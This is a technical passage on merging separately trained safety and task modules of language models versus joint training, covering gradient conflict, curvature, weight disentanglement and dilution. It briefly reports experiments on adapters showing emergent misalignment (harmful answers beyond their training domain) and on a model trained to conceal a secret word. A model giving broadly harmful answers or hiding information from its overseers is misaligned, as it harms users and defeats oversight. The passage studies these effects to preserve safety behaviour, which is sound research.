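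Newer papers still disagree about using fixed task weights. *WePM* (2026) trains a model on text and images with fixed task weights and a fixed amount of data from each task, and does not change gradient directions. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) argues that fixed weights are flawed because its report-writing and clinical tasks conflict, and cites a "negative ratio" of 53.8% as confirmation. If this is the share of measurements in which the two tasks' gradients have a negative cosine, it is weak evidence of conflict, since unrelated gradients would have a negative cosine about half the time.

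*SURF* (2026) shows that varying the loss weights reaches the entire Pareto front under hidden convexity, a condition in which a suitable change of variables makes the problem convex. Without such a condition, varying the weights can miss parts of the front. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) restates this limitation and notes that Chebyshev scalarization avoids it by minimising the largest weighted loss instead of the sum. In the three-model example with equal weights, this method picks the balanced model because its larger loss is 0.6, compared with 1 for each of the other two. A developer who wants balance can therefore change the objective without editing any gradients.

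Gradient conflict can be rare in language model pretraining. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured gradients while pretraining a model with a billion weights on six languages and another with 750 million weights on six kinds of English text. Cosine similarities between the gradients for different languages seldom fell below −0.1, and those for different kinds of English text stayed mostly positive. PCGrad had little conflict to remove and performed about as well as plain mixing.

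Li and colleagues improved on fixed mixtures by adjusting each source's share of the data during training, based on the size and noisiness of its gradients. In a model trained on English and Hindi, average accuracy rose by 7.1%. They did not compare against a full sweep of fixed mixtures like that of Xin and colleagues, so the result does not settle the dispute, but it does show that changing the shares can help even when gradients hardly conflict.

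These runs used all their data to train one objective, predicting the next piece of text. Safety training can reward a model for refusing requests similar to those that task training rewards it for answering, so a safety module and a task module may conflict much more than two languages do.

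## How gradient conflict carries over to separately trained modules

Gradient conflict compares two gradients at the same weights. Joint training always has such a shared point, but separately trained safety and task modules share only the base model they start from. After the first update, the two runs are at different weights, and neither uses the other's gradient. Gradient conflict still carries over exactly to the merge if each run takes a single plain gradient step, but the connection weakens as the runs get longer.

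### The one-step case

Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, proved the exact result for full-batch gradient descent. This method computes every gradient from the whole training set, so one epoch is one update. Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of the safety loss $L_s$ and the task loss $L_t$ at the base weights $\theta_0$, and let $\eta$ be the step size. One step of each run gives

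$$\theta_s = \theta_0 - \eta g_s, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_0 - \eta g_t ,$$

so the task vectors are $\tau_s = -\eta g_s$ and $\tau_t = -\eta g_t$. Adding both to the base with the coefficient $\lambda$ gives

$$\theta_0 + \lambda(\tau_s + \tau_t) = \theta_0 - \lambda\eta\,(g_s + g_t).$$

The right-hand side is one step of joint training on $L_s + L_t$ with step size $\lambda\eta$, so the merge coefficient scales the learning rate. If the modules have separate coefficients, the merge equals one joint step on $\lambda_s L_s + \lambda_t L_t$, which is training with fixed task weights.

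After one step, the cosine between two task vectors equals the cosine between the two gradients, and everything that holds for a small joint step also holds for the merge. Applying PCGrad to the task vectors would give the same result as applying it to the gradients.

### What later steps change

The second step already breaks the equality. Let $H_s$ and $H_t$ be the Hessians of the two losses, the matrices of second derivatives that describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. In the separate safety run, only the safety step has moved the weights, so the second gradient is about $g_s - \eta H_s g_s$. In joint training the task's step has moved them too, and the second safety gradient is about $g_s - \eta H_s(g_s + g_t)$. The same holds for the task with the roles swapped. With $\lambda = 1$, the difference after two steps is

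$$\theta_{\text{merge}} - \theta_{\text{joint}} \approx -\eta^2\,(H_s g_t + H_t g_s).$$

The product $H_s g_t$ is the change in the safety gradient caused by the task's step. In joint training, if that step moves the weights somewhere worse for safety, the next safety gradient works to correct it. The separate safety run never included the task's step, so the merged weights lack this correction.

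Zhou and colleagues extend the calculation to any number of steps. The terms proportional to $\eta$ cancel between the merge and joint training, and what remains is a sum of missed corrections like the one above, each of them a Hessian multiplied by a gradient. (Their theorem prints this remainder with a plus sign, but the proof in their appendix gives the minus sign, which is correct.)

Plain averaging, with $\lambda = \tfrac12$, has a neater remainder after two steps:

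$$\theta_{\text{merge}} - \theta_{\text{joint}} \approx -\tfrac14\eta^2\,(H_s - H_t)(g_t - g_s).$$

If the two losses have the same curvature, averaging the weights still matches joint training to this order, even when the gradients point in opposite directions. A negative cosine between the gradients is therefore not enough to make the two results differ, and the size of any difference depends on curvature.

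The theorem assumes plain gradient descent with a fixed step size, but language models are usually fine-tuned with Adam, which breaks this assumption from the first step. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent size, so its first update is close to $+\eta$ or $-\eta$ for every weight. Suppose the safety gradient for some weight is 10 and the task gradient is −1. The first Adam steps from separate training cancel when added, whereas the first step of joint training uses the summed gradient of 9 and moves the weight by about $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the safety loss. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the theorem's co-authors, lists the extension to Adam and to mini-batch training as open.

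With LoRA, two adapters trained for one step each add up to a joint LoRA step if they also started from the same random $A$. Because $B$ starts at zero, the first gradient step changes only $B$, and the resulting weight change is the full gradient restricted to the directions spanned by the rows of $A$. If the runs start from different $A$ matrices, each keeps a different part of its gradient.

Keeping a merge close to joint training also requires a short training run, not just small steps. Zhou and colleagues bound the remainder for simple feed-forward classifiers, and the bound grows with $\eta^2 k(k-1)/2$ for $k$ steps of size $\eta$. For long runs this is roughly half the square of $\eta k$, the total amount of training, so halving the step size and doubling the number of steps leaves it almost unchanged.

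### Evidence from image models

When Zhou and colleagues studied longer fine-tuning on seven image-classification datasets, the first epoch contributed the largest share of the total gradient length over five epochs. They also report that gradients from the first five epochs kept a cosine above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient. Crisostomi instead describes the measurement as the cosine between the first gradient and the running total of gradients, and gives lower figures: above 0.8 at the second epoch and above 0.6 through the tenth.

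Comparing the first gradient with the running total can overstate how closely later gradients follow it, because the total includes the first gradient. If the second gradient were at right angles to the first and three-quarters as long, the cosine similarity would still be 0.8. The early gradient clearly matters, but later epochs could still move the weights in a different direction.

Zhou and colleagues merged models after one epoch of training on each task and again after full convergence, and the two merged models performed about equally well. The converged models were better at their own tasks before merging, so the one-epoch models must have kept more of their smaller gains, proportionally, after the merge.

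Zhou and colleagues attribute this to one-epoch task vectors approximating gradients better. But those vectors are also shorter, and a short vector may do less damage regardless of how well it approximates a gradient. The comparison does not separate the two explanations. It also does not justify stopping safety training after one epoch, because the models tested were image classifiers, and a safety module trained so briefly may refuse too little.

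### An example with perpendicular modules

A model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, is enough to show harm without any conflict. Let the safety loss be

$$L_s = \tfrac12\left[(x-1)^2 + 0.1\,y^2\right].$$

The base is $(0,0)$, where the loss is 0.5. The safety module is $(1,0)$, which brings the loss to zero. We then merge it with a task module that changes only $y$.

| Merge | Resulting weights | Safety loss | Safety gain retained |
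|---|---|---|---|
| Safety module alone | (1, 0) | 0 | 100% |
| Task vector (0, 2) added | (1, 2) | 0.2 | 60% |
| Task vector (0, 4) added | (1, 4) | 0.8 | −60% |
| Average with (0, 2) | (0.5, 1) | 0.175 | 65% |
| Average with (0, 4) | (0.5, 2) | 0.325 | 35% |

With the longer task vector, adding the two modules at full strength leaves the model less safe than the base, even though the modules are perpendicular. Because they change different weights, there would be no sign disagreement for TIES to resolve.

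The gradients at the base give no warning either. The safety gradient there is $(-1, 0)$, so it is at right angles to the gradient of any task loss that depends only on $y$. And at $(1,0)$, where safety training ended, the safety gradient is zero. A small enough step in any direction from there has almost no effect on safety. The harm comes from the size of the step and the curvature of the safety loss along it:

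$$L_s(\theta_0 + \tau_s + \tau_t) - L_s(\theta_0 + \tau_s) = \tfrac12\,\tau_t^\top H_s\,\tau_t .$$

This holds for any quadratic safety loss once safety training has reached the minimum. Dividing by the safety module's own gain, $\tfrac12\tau_s^\top H_s\tau_s$, gives

$$R = 1 - \frac{\tau_t^\top H_s\,\tau_t}{\tau_s^\top H_s\,\tau_s}.$$

The damage grows with the square of the task vector's length and does not depend on the angle between the modules. Doubling the length from 2 to 4 raises the damage from 40% of the gain to 160%, while a task vector of $(0, 0.4)$ would do only 1.6%. This is one reason why modules from short training runs may merge well even if the gradient explanation is wrong.

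Averaging halves both modules. Halving the safety module loses 25% of the gain, before counting any damage from the task module. Halving the task module cuts that damage to a quarter, from 40% to 10% for the shorter vector and from 160% to 40% for the longer one. Averaging therefore protects safety better here in both cases, and by a wide margin when the task module is large, but it keeps only half of the task vector.

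Real refusal behaviour may not follow the loss this smoothly, since the loss can rise for a while before the model suddenly starts answering harmful requests. The obvious merge to test for the same effect in a language model is that of the refusal and harm-grading modules described earlier.

### Weight disentanglement

If the angle between modules is the wrong test, a better one would check whether the task module changes the model's output on safety inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, turned this into a definition. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the model's output on input $x$, and let $D_s$ and $D_t$ be the sets of safety and task inputs, with no input in both. The model is weight-disentangled for the two modules if, over the range of coefficients considered,

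$$f(x;\,\theta_0 + \lambda_s\tau_s + \lambda_t\tau_t) = \begin{cases} f(x;\,\theta_0 + \lambda_s\tau_s) & \text{for } x \text{ in } D_s,\\ f(x;\,\theta_0 + \lambda_t\tau_t) & \text{for } x \text{ in } D_t,\\ f(x;\,\theta_0) & \text{for all other } x. \end{cases}$$

When modules are disentangled, each one affects the merged model's outputs only on its own inputs. This doesn't depend on how good those outputs are, so a bad module can still be perfectly disentangled.

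Real models satisfy this only approximately. The disentanglement error measures the shortfall by comparing the merged model with each single-module model on that module's inputs:

$$\xi = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_s}\!\left[d\big(f(x;\theta_0+\lambda_s\tau_s),\, f(x;\theta_{\text{merge}})\big)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_t}\!\left[d\big(f(x;\theta_0+\lambda_t\tau_t),\, f(x;\theta_{\text{merge}})\big)\right].$$

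For classifiers, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues set $d$ to 1 if the predicted class changes and 0 otherwise. An error of 0.3 could mean that merging changed the predicted class on 20% of one module's inputs and 10% of the other's.

On CLIP, a model pretrained to match pictures with captions, the error for several pairs of image tasks was close to zero in a small region around the pretrained weights and rose once both coefficients went above 1. Pretraining seems to create this region. Randomly initialised networks of the same design averaged 48.5% accuracy when fine-tuned separately on eight tasks, but the sum of their task vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%.

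Leaving the region can reduce accuracy. In *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) added eight ordinary task vectors to a small CLIP model at full strength. Average accuracy fell to 32.0%, below the pretrained model's 48.4%. With a tuned coefficient, the same vectors reached 73.5%, compared with 90.9% for separate models. Tuning the coefficient therefore raised retention, calculated from these averages, from −39% to 59% without changing any module's direction.

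Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether disentanglement just means that the network behaves almost linearly near its pretrained weights. They replaced the network with its first-order approximation around $\theta_0$. When they put the existing task vectors into this linearised model, merged accuracy dropped from 71.4% to 57.1%, so the merges had also relied on the network's nonlinear behaviour. The linearised model was still better disentangled, and fine-tuning it directly, instead of reusing the existing vectors, raised merged accuracy to 76.5%.

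Safety modules fit the definition of weight disentanglement awkwardly because their inputs overlap with those of the task modules. A question about a lethal dose of a medicine belongs to both a medical module and a safety module, and the definition doesn't specify the correct output. Weight disentanglement is a reasonable goal for requests that only one module should affect. For requests that belong to both, a developer has to decide which module should prevail, and a low disentanglement error on other requests doesn't help with that decision.

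### Training modules to be disentangled

Two methods from 2026 try to create disentanglement during fine-tuning. Porrello and colleagues work with the linearised model, where adding the task module changes the output on a safety input $x$ by $\lambda_t J(x)\tau_t$. Here $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, which lists how each output responds to each weight. The average squared change over the safety data is

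$$\text{drift} = \lambda_t^2\,\tau_t^\top G_s\,\tau_t, \qquad G_s = \text{average of } J(x)^\top J(x).$$

This has the same form as the harm in the two-weight example, with $G_s$, a kind of curvature matrix, in place of $H_s$. Adding it as a penalty while training the task module discourages large moves along directions that affect safety outputs and leaves other directions unconstrained. The people training the task module need only $G_s$, not the harmful prompts used to compute it.

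The full matrix has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it too large to store, so Porrello and colleagues approximate it with two small matrices per layer. Between 128 and 256 examples were enough to estimate these. In linearised fine-tuning of the small CLIP model, their penalty raised the accuracy of full-strength addition from 76.7% to 85.8%. Tuning the coefficient afterwards added only 0.2 points, so little accuracy is lost by skipping this step when validation data isn't available for every task.

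Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, use no information about the other task at all. Their method, OrthoReg, adds this penalty to each run:

$$\sum_{\text{layers}} \big\|\Delta W^\top \Delta W - I\big\|_F^2 .$$

The method pushes the columns of each layer's weight change $\Delta W$ towards being perpendicular to one another and having length 1. Liu and colleagues argue that this also makes different modules' task vectors more nearly perpendicular, and the cosines they measured between those vectors fell. Merged accuracy rose from 70.3% to 73.4% on the small CLIP model and from 84.1% to 88.2% on a large one.

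On the large model, the merged accuracy reached 100.1% of the separate models' accuracy, up from 89.2%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as almost no interference, but the ratio also improves if the separate models get worse. Dividing the reported figures implies that the separate models' accuracy fell from about 94% to 88% on the large model and from about 91% to 78% on the small one. Interference did decrease, since merged accuracy rose in absolute terms, but much of the improvement in the ratio came from weaker separate models. For a safety module, losing that much accuracy before merging could matter more than the interference avoided.

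The theory behind OrthoReg also depends on a doubtful assumption. Non-interference requires $J(x)\tau_t = 0$ on safety inputs, but the proof replaces this with a small cosine between $\tau_t$ and $\tau_s$, assuming that the Jacobian on a task's inputs points roughly along that task's own vector. This assumption fails in the two-weight example, because the safety loss also depends on $y$, a weight that safety training did not change. The penalty controls the length of the update as well as its direction, and controlling the length may explain much of the benefit.

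### Corrections that separate runs miss

The gradient cosine at the base therefore carries over from joint training as a description of the first step. The repeated adjustment that follows in joint training has no counterpart in a merge. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, give a formula for where that adjustment leads. If both losses are quadratic and equally weighted, joint training ends at

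$$\theta_{\text{joint}} = (H_s + H_t)^{-1}(H_s\theta_s + H_t\theta_t).$$

A curvature-weighted average of the two fine-tuned models counts each model more in directions where its loss curves more sharply. Plain averaging is the special case where the two losses have the same curvature.

If the task loss in the example is $\tfrac12\cdot 0.1\,(y-4)^2$, a separate task run ends at $y = 4$, however shallow the loss is. Joint training ends at $(1, 2)$, which preserves 60% of the safety gain and 75% of the task gain. Full-strength addition preserved all of the task gain but left safety worse than it started, by 60% of the gain from safety training alone.

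A developer could reach the same point by halving the task coefficient, so tuning replaces some of the missing correction. But suppose the task also needs a third weight $z$ to be 4, and the safety loss does not depend on $z$. Joint training still stops at $y = 2$ and takes $z$ to 4. Halving the coefficient takes both to 2, because a single coefficient scales the harmful and harmless parts of a module together.

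Zangooei and colleagues compared joint training with merging on Qwen3-8B, using LoRA adapters that judge whether a response meets a given criterion. One adapter learned to grade single responses and another to compare pairs. On grading single responses, measured by average F1 (which combines precision and recall), joint training scored 90.4, the grading adapter alone 87.9, and the merges between 81.3 and 86.6, depending on the coefficient. Joint training scored highest on all six criteria.

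They built the pairs from the same items as the single responses to suit joint training. They point out that an earlier project, Prometheus 2, collected its two datasets separately and found that merging worked better than joint training. Averaging can cancel errors that two runs make independently, so a merge can sometimes outperform joint training.

*Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching* (2023) has an exact expression for the gap between a merge and the jointly trained model, with no assumption of small steps:

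$$\theta_{\text{joint}} - (\lambda_s\theta_s + \lambda_t\theta_t) = -\lambda_s\big[\nabla L_s(\theta_{\text{joint}}) - \nabla L_s(\theta_s)\big] - \lambda_t\big[\nabla L_t(\theta_{\text{joint}}) - \nabla L_t(\theta_t)\big].$$

The formula holds if every run reaches a minimum and includes the same quadratic penalty on the weights, scaled to strength 1. Each bracket compares one loss's gradient at two sets of weights, whereas gradient conflict compares two losses' gradients at the same weights. Two modules can therefore have no gradient conflict at the base and still have a large mismatch by the end of training. Computing the mismatch exactly requires the jointly trained model, but merging is meant to avoid joint training.

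Merging more often restores some of the correction. Zhou and colleagues describe earlier experiments that alternated short fine-tuning runs with merges, each round starting from the last merged model. For the same total amount of training, more frequent merging gave better results. Like the restarts in ForkMerge, each merge brings the tasks back to shared weights. This requires everyone to keep training together, which a developer who downloads a finished safety module cannot do.

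Porrello and colleagues' results on six language tasks suggest how much the missing information matters. They used T5-base, a small text model whose separately fine-tuned copies averaged 85.9%. Merging ordinary task vectors gave 75.7%, linearised fine-tuning raised this to 76.9%, and adding the curvature penalty raised it to 78.7%. A rival method that used the other tasks' data during training reached 81.3%, and joint training reached 83.6%.

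## Interference between modules whose updates do not oppose each other

In the two-weight example, a task module at right angles to a safety module could still ruin it if the task module was long enough. In a real language model, the refusal and harm-grading modules of Choudhary and colleagues are nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.011 between their task vectors, so overall neither module undoes the other's changes. Yet all four merges kept most of the refusal ability and lost most of the grading ability.

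One possible reason is size, because the refusal module was several times longer than the grading module. Another is dilution, because an averaging merge scales each module down and mixes in changes that don't contribute to its behaviour. A merged model can also lack a behaviour because neither module had it.

### Unequal size

The refusal module was trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading module on about 9,000, so the refusal module received roughly 29 times as many updates. Its change to each layer had a length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) between 0.84 and 1.41, compared with 0.20 to 0.35 for the grading module. Choudhary and colleagues gave the two modules equal weight in every merge. Every merged model refused at least 81% of jailbreak prompts, but none correctly graded more than 12.9% of medical prompts on the four-level harm scale.

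Choudhary and colleagues attribute the interference to the difference in size between the two modules' updates. This makes sense for TIES, which resolves each sign conflict in favor of the larger change. It is less obvious for linear averaging, which halves both updates regardless of their size.

Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, give a geometric argument. Suppose two task vectors are perpendicular and the shorter one, $\tau_1$, is $\delta$ times as long as $\tau_2$. Then

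$$\cos(\tau_1+\tau_2,\ \tau_1) = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}, \qquad \cos(\tau_1+\tau_2,\ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}} .$$

If the refusal update is 4.5 times as long as the grading update, their sum has a cosine of 0.98 with the refusal update and only 0.22 with the grading update. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the merged model will behave like the module with the longer update.

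The geometry is correct, but I don't think it explains the loss by itself.

Close to the base weights, merging the grading update $\tau_1$ and the refusal update $\tau_2$ changes the output on an input $x$ by about $J(x)\tau_1 + J(x)\tau_2$, so lengthening $\tau_2$ does not change the first term. A long refusal update does harm only if its direction already alters the answers to grading prompts, an effect that length magnifies, or if it moves the weights so far that the approximation fails.

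Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal module on 9,000 examples and repeated every merge to separate the effect of size from that of the amount of data. Results are in per cent.

| Model | Grading accuracy, full data | Grading accuracy, matched data | Jailbreaks refused, full data | Jailbreaks refused, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading module alone | 77.0 | 77.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
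| Refusal module alone | 0.8 | 0.4 | 88.0 | 77.0 |
| Linear average | 12.7 | 10.5 | 81.1 | 58.8 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 10.5 | 81.2 | 58.8 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 0.4 | 82.2 | 69.2 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 20.0 | 85.3 | 29.2 |

Matching the data did not restore grading under averaging, SLERP or TIES. Under averaging, retention of refusal fell from 88% to 62%, and retention of grading fell from 16% to 13%. If the refusal module had been crowding out grading, shrinking it should have helped. No merging rule kept both behaviours. DARE with TIES recovered some grading, but its refusal rate dropped almost to the base model's 28.7%.

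Choudhary and colleagues read this run as causal support for the size explanation. That seems too strong, because only one of the four rules responded as predicted. The smaller refusal module was also worse at refusing before merging, so its size and its refusal ability changed together. The evidence that it shrank is a roughly fortyfold drop in the number of large weight changes, which does not show how close the two modules came to equal length. The missing experiment, which they name themselves, is to merge the full-data modules after rescaling them to the same length. It would also help to test the grading module alone at half strength. If that model already grades badly, the refusal module did not cause the result under averaging.

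Some of the lost accuracy may come from invalid answers rather than worse judgement, though this is an inference from the scores. The base model grades 0.3% of prompts correctly, whereas random guessing among four equally common grades would get about 25%, which suggests that the model seldom replies with a valid grade. The averaged model's 12.7% is also below chance, so it may have partly lost the answer format while keeping some ability to tell mild harm from severe harm. Comparing only the probabilities that the merged model gives to the four grades would test this.

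The modules may also conflict in behaviour even though their weight changes are nearly perpendicular, because a harmful medical question should get a grade from the task module and a refusal from the safety module.

Choudhary and colleagues also looked for the damage inside the network by searching for the smallest set of attention heads (the components that pass information between words) that each model needs. Of the heads that only the grading module needed, 43% were still necessary after averaging, compared with 82% of those that only the refusal module needed. For SLERP the figures were 67% and 71%. But SLERP and averaging produced practically the same weights here, so much of the difference between their figures must come from the search, which can find different sets of heads for the same model. The counts are therefore weak evidence for the size explanation.

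Yoshida and colleagues ran a cleaner test on image models. They fine-tuned CLIP on eight tasks, then retrained one task at a time with a learning rate ten times higher, which made its task vector five to seven times longer. The separate models' average accuracy barely changed, from 89.9% to 89.3%, but merged accuracy fell from 70.4% to 63.6% under task arithmetic and from 74.0% to 59.1% under TIES. On a larger CLIP model, most merging rules also lost accuracy, though Iso-CTS did not. The higher learning rate could have changed more than the vector's length, but shrinking the long vector and briefly retraining it brought merged accuracy under task arithmetic back to 70.0%.

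Rescaling without retraining may achieve much less. *Task Alignment* (2026) shrank four vision modules, layer by layer, to the length of the shortest and then averaged them. The merged model reached 0.878 of the reference performance, compared with 0.877 for a plain average and 0.886 for task arithmetic. Shrinking a module can weaken its performance on its own task, which may cancel what the others gain. Equalizing the modules' sizes is therefore not enough to prevent damage from merging, although unequal sizes can clearly cause it.

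### Dilution

Zhou and Rodolà (2026, *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*) studied how merging affects behaviours that nobody trained for directly. One set of experiments used public LoRA adapters fine-tuned on bad medical or financial advice. These adapters give bad advice in their own domain, as trained, but they also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Developers want to remove this behaviour, but it is a good test of what survives a merge.

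Zhou and Rodolà mixed each adapter with a second one:

$$\Delta W(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\Delta W_{\text{first}} + \lambda\,\Delta W_{\text{second}} .$$

In the main experiments with harmless partners, the researchers rescaled the second adapter to match the first one's length in each weight matrix, so a difference in size could not explain the outcome. The table shows the percentage of broad misalignment that the bad-medical adapters retained. The misaligned partner is the financial adapter, and its rows compare the merge with a linear interpolation between the two adapters' scores.

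| Base model and partner | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | 89 | 91 | 83 | 96 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, harmless partner | 78 | 62 | 37 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | 92 | 86 | 88 | 83 | 92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless partner | 77 | 45 | 19 | 5 | 1 |

When both adapters carried the broad misalignment, it survived at every mixing weight. When a misaligned adapter was mixed with a harmless one, the misalignment fell much faster than that adapter's share of the mix. At λ = 0.4, the misaligned Qwen adapter still had 60% of its strength, but only 10% of the broad misalignment remained.

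The trained behaviour survived merging better than the broad misalignment did. In the same Qwen merge, 37% of the bad medical advice remained. Across four adapters and seven mixing weights, the trained behaviour survived significantly better in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly worse in none. Two further partners, trained on mathematics and retrieval, gave the same pattern, as did a random adapter of matched length. The random adapter left 38% of the Qwen medical adapter's broad misalignment and 67% of its trained behaviour, so a partner can cause the loss without teaching anything contrary.

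Zhou and Rodolà found that both behaviours were close to zero at an equal mix under every merging rule they compared. Averaging also left the grading module at half strength, so dilution is a plausible cause of the lost grading even without the size gap. However, full fine-tuning of a small model may respond differently from LoRA adapters on larger ones.

Zhou and Rodolà suggest that the trained behaviour is more redundant, meaning that different parts of the adapter can support it. When they kept only random subsets of an adapter's changes, without merging it with anything, the trained behaviour survived better in all 30 comparisons. Confidence may also matter. Yoshida and colleagues trained image models with label smoothing, which discourages near-certain predictions. The separate models' accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy after merging with task arithmetic fell from 70.4% to 51.0%.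 If a model scores the right answer only slightly above the others, a smaller disturbance from merging is enough to change its output.

A safety module may have a similar problem, though these experiments did not test one. Training on a fixed set of harmful requests is usually meant to make the model refuse unfamiliar harmful requests too. If this broader refusal behavior is less redundant than the trained refusals, a merge could remove it first. A test set that resembles the training data would then make the merged model look safer than it is.

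TIES and similar rules can worsen interference when the modules are unrelated. Two unrelated vectors have opposite signs on about half of their shared weights by chance, and TIES discards one of the two changes at each of those weights. When 10% of a partner was mixed into the Qwen medical adapter, TIES kept 48% of the broad misalignment and 66% of the trained behaviour, while linear merging kept 85% of both. DARE without TIES preserved about as much as linear merging.

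Modules with nearly perpendicular updates can still merge well if they support much the same behaviour. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to operate simulated apps, one on easy tasks and the other on harder ones. Their task vectors had a cosine of only 0.06 to 0.10. The separate models, their merges and a jointly trained model all completed 12 to 16% of the test tasks, compared with 6.6% for the base model. With 168 tasks, the experiment could have missed modest differences, and the merges scored below the separate models on a finer measure that gave partial credit. But each model had already learned much of what the other had learned, so diluting their updates removed less.

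Dilution can be severe even when the modules' vectors point in similar directions. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, the cosines between pairs of modules were 0.42 to 0.47, yet joint training scored 65 to 68 points higher than a four-way average, which reduced each module to a quarter of its original strength.

### Behaviours that only joint training produces

Zhou and Rodolà's other experiments used activation oracles, adapters that let a model answer questions about another model's internal activity. One adapter had learned to classify that activity, another to answer questions about hidden instructions, and a joint adapter had learned both. Each adapter was tested on a task none of them had trained on, uncovering a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal. The separate adapters succeeded at most 9.5% of the time, and the joint adapter 23.7%.

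Merging the separate adapters gave between 6.2% and 12.6%, depending on the merging rule and coefficients. The best merge kept 53% of the joint adapter's success at finding secret words and 84% of its gain in classification.

To see why, Zhou and Rodolà looked for the combination of the two separate adapters closest to the joint one:

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\ \big\|\Delta W_{\text{joint}} - \alpha\,\Delta W_1 - \beta\,\Delta W_2\big\|_F^2 .$$

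The best combination captured 37% of the joint adapter's squared length on Qwen3-8B and 30% on Gemma-2-9B-IT. Allowing separate coefficients for each adapted weight matrix raised these figures only to 40% and 33%.

Merging can fail to reproduce joint training even when the modules' updates do not oppose each other. Suppose two separately trained modules change a model's three weights by $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, while joint training changes them by $(0.6, 0.6, 1.1)$. Every weighted sum of the modules leaves the third weight unchanged. The closest sum is $(0.6, 0.6, 0)$, which captures $0.72/1.93$, or 37%, of the joint update's squared length. A merging rule that removes opposition between updates cannot improve this result, because these updates do not oppose each other.

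A low captured share does not prove the behaviour is out of reach, however, because different weights can produce similar behaviour. In *Altair-Nidhogg*'s small model, the weight changes from two joint runs with different random seeds had a cosine of about 0.60, so by the same measure one run would capture only 36% of the other. None of the merges Zhou and Rodolà tried came near the joint adapter's success, which is stronger evidence that the behaviour is out of reach. They also added the missing component back gradually, and success rose almost linearly from 9.7% to 23.7%. With that component alone, the model found no secret words.

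Merging can produce an ability that neither module has. In *LoRA Soups*, Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) merged a mathematics adapter and a coding adapter for Llama-7B and tested the model on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with awkward numbers. The model had to write a program to compute each answer. It solved 14.2% of the problems with the mathematics adapter alone, 8.0% with the coding adapter alone, and 21.1% with the two merged. Joint training on both datasets reached 18.8%. They calculate that at least 5% of the problems were solved by the merged model but by neither adapter alone, assuming that each adapter could still solve every problem the base model could.

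They learned the merge coefficients for each layer from a small sample of both datasets, and this worked better than fixed equal coefficients. The task also divides neatly into two skills, working out the calculation and writing it as code. Finding a secret word may not divide this way. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the gains from many merging methods shrink when a test requires combinations of abilities that no source model has.

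Joint training is not guaranteed to be safer than merging either. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) compared merging a general module and a safety module with training on mixed data in six languages. After supervised fine-tuning, the mixed-data model gave 56.6% fewer harmful answers than the base model, and a SLERP merge gave 58.2% fewer. The merge also did better on general questions. But the general module alone cut harmful answers by 41.4%, so the two modules shared part of the safety behaviour, which is the favourable case in Zhou and Rodolà's results.

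### Safety that needs task knowledge

A model can refuse a plainly worded harmful request without knowing much about the subject, but recognising the same hazard in technical language may require knowledge that comes from a task module. *SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3,000 harmful requests in six scientific fields. Many of the requests use specialist terms instead of familiar names. GPT-4.1 gave almost no harmful answers on an older test of plain requests, but it broke the safety policy on 50.3% of the scientific ones. Six models with specialist training broke it on 59 to 92%.

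These results show that a model with scientific knowledge and a general habit of refusing does not always refuse hazardous scientific requests. Training can close much of this gap, since the safest model in the comparison broke the policy on only 10.6% of requests. However, none of these experiments tested merging separate modules.

Two other papers connect safety with domain knowledge. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) argues that a specialised model's skill in its field and its safety judgements there draw on the same knowledge, but this is a premise of the paper's formal argument, not a measured result. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) describes a method for converting the weights of unsafe expert models into safer ones. One version improved safety in all eight domains tested but lost much of the legal and financial knowledge. Another kept nearly all the knowledge but did not reliably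 prevent unsafe answers where harmful and harmless information were closely mixed.

Some safety behaviour may therefore be like the secret-word task, in that joint training can produce it and merging cannot. The GSM-Hard result suggests how this inference could be wrong. A chemistry module might make a hazard recognisable inside the network, and a separately trained refusal module might then respond to it, much as the coding adapter turned the mathematics adapter's reasoning into a program.

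An experiment could settle this for a given pair of modules by using requests that neither handles safely alone, because the refusal module misses the hazard and the chemistry module understands the request but answers it. If joint training on both datasets produces refusals to these requests and a wide search over merges does not, those merges cannot produce the behaviour, even if the two modules' updates do not oppose each other.

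## Measures of task affinity and how well they predict a merge

Training on two tasks separately and jointly, then searching over merges, shows well how one pair of modules interferes, but it takes far more compute than the merge itself. Measuring the modules before merging to predict how much of each behaviour will survive would take less. Multi-task learning has measures of task affinity, which estimate how much training on one task helps or harms another. Most of them assume joint training, and some of the information they need is missing once the two modules have been trained.

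### Looking one step ahead

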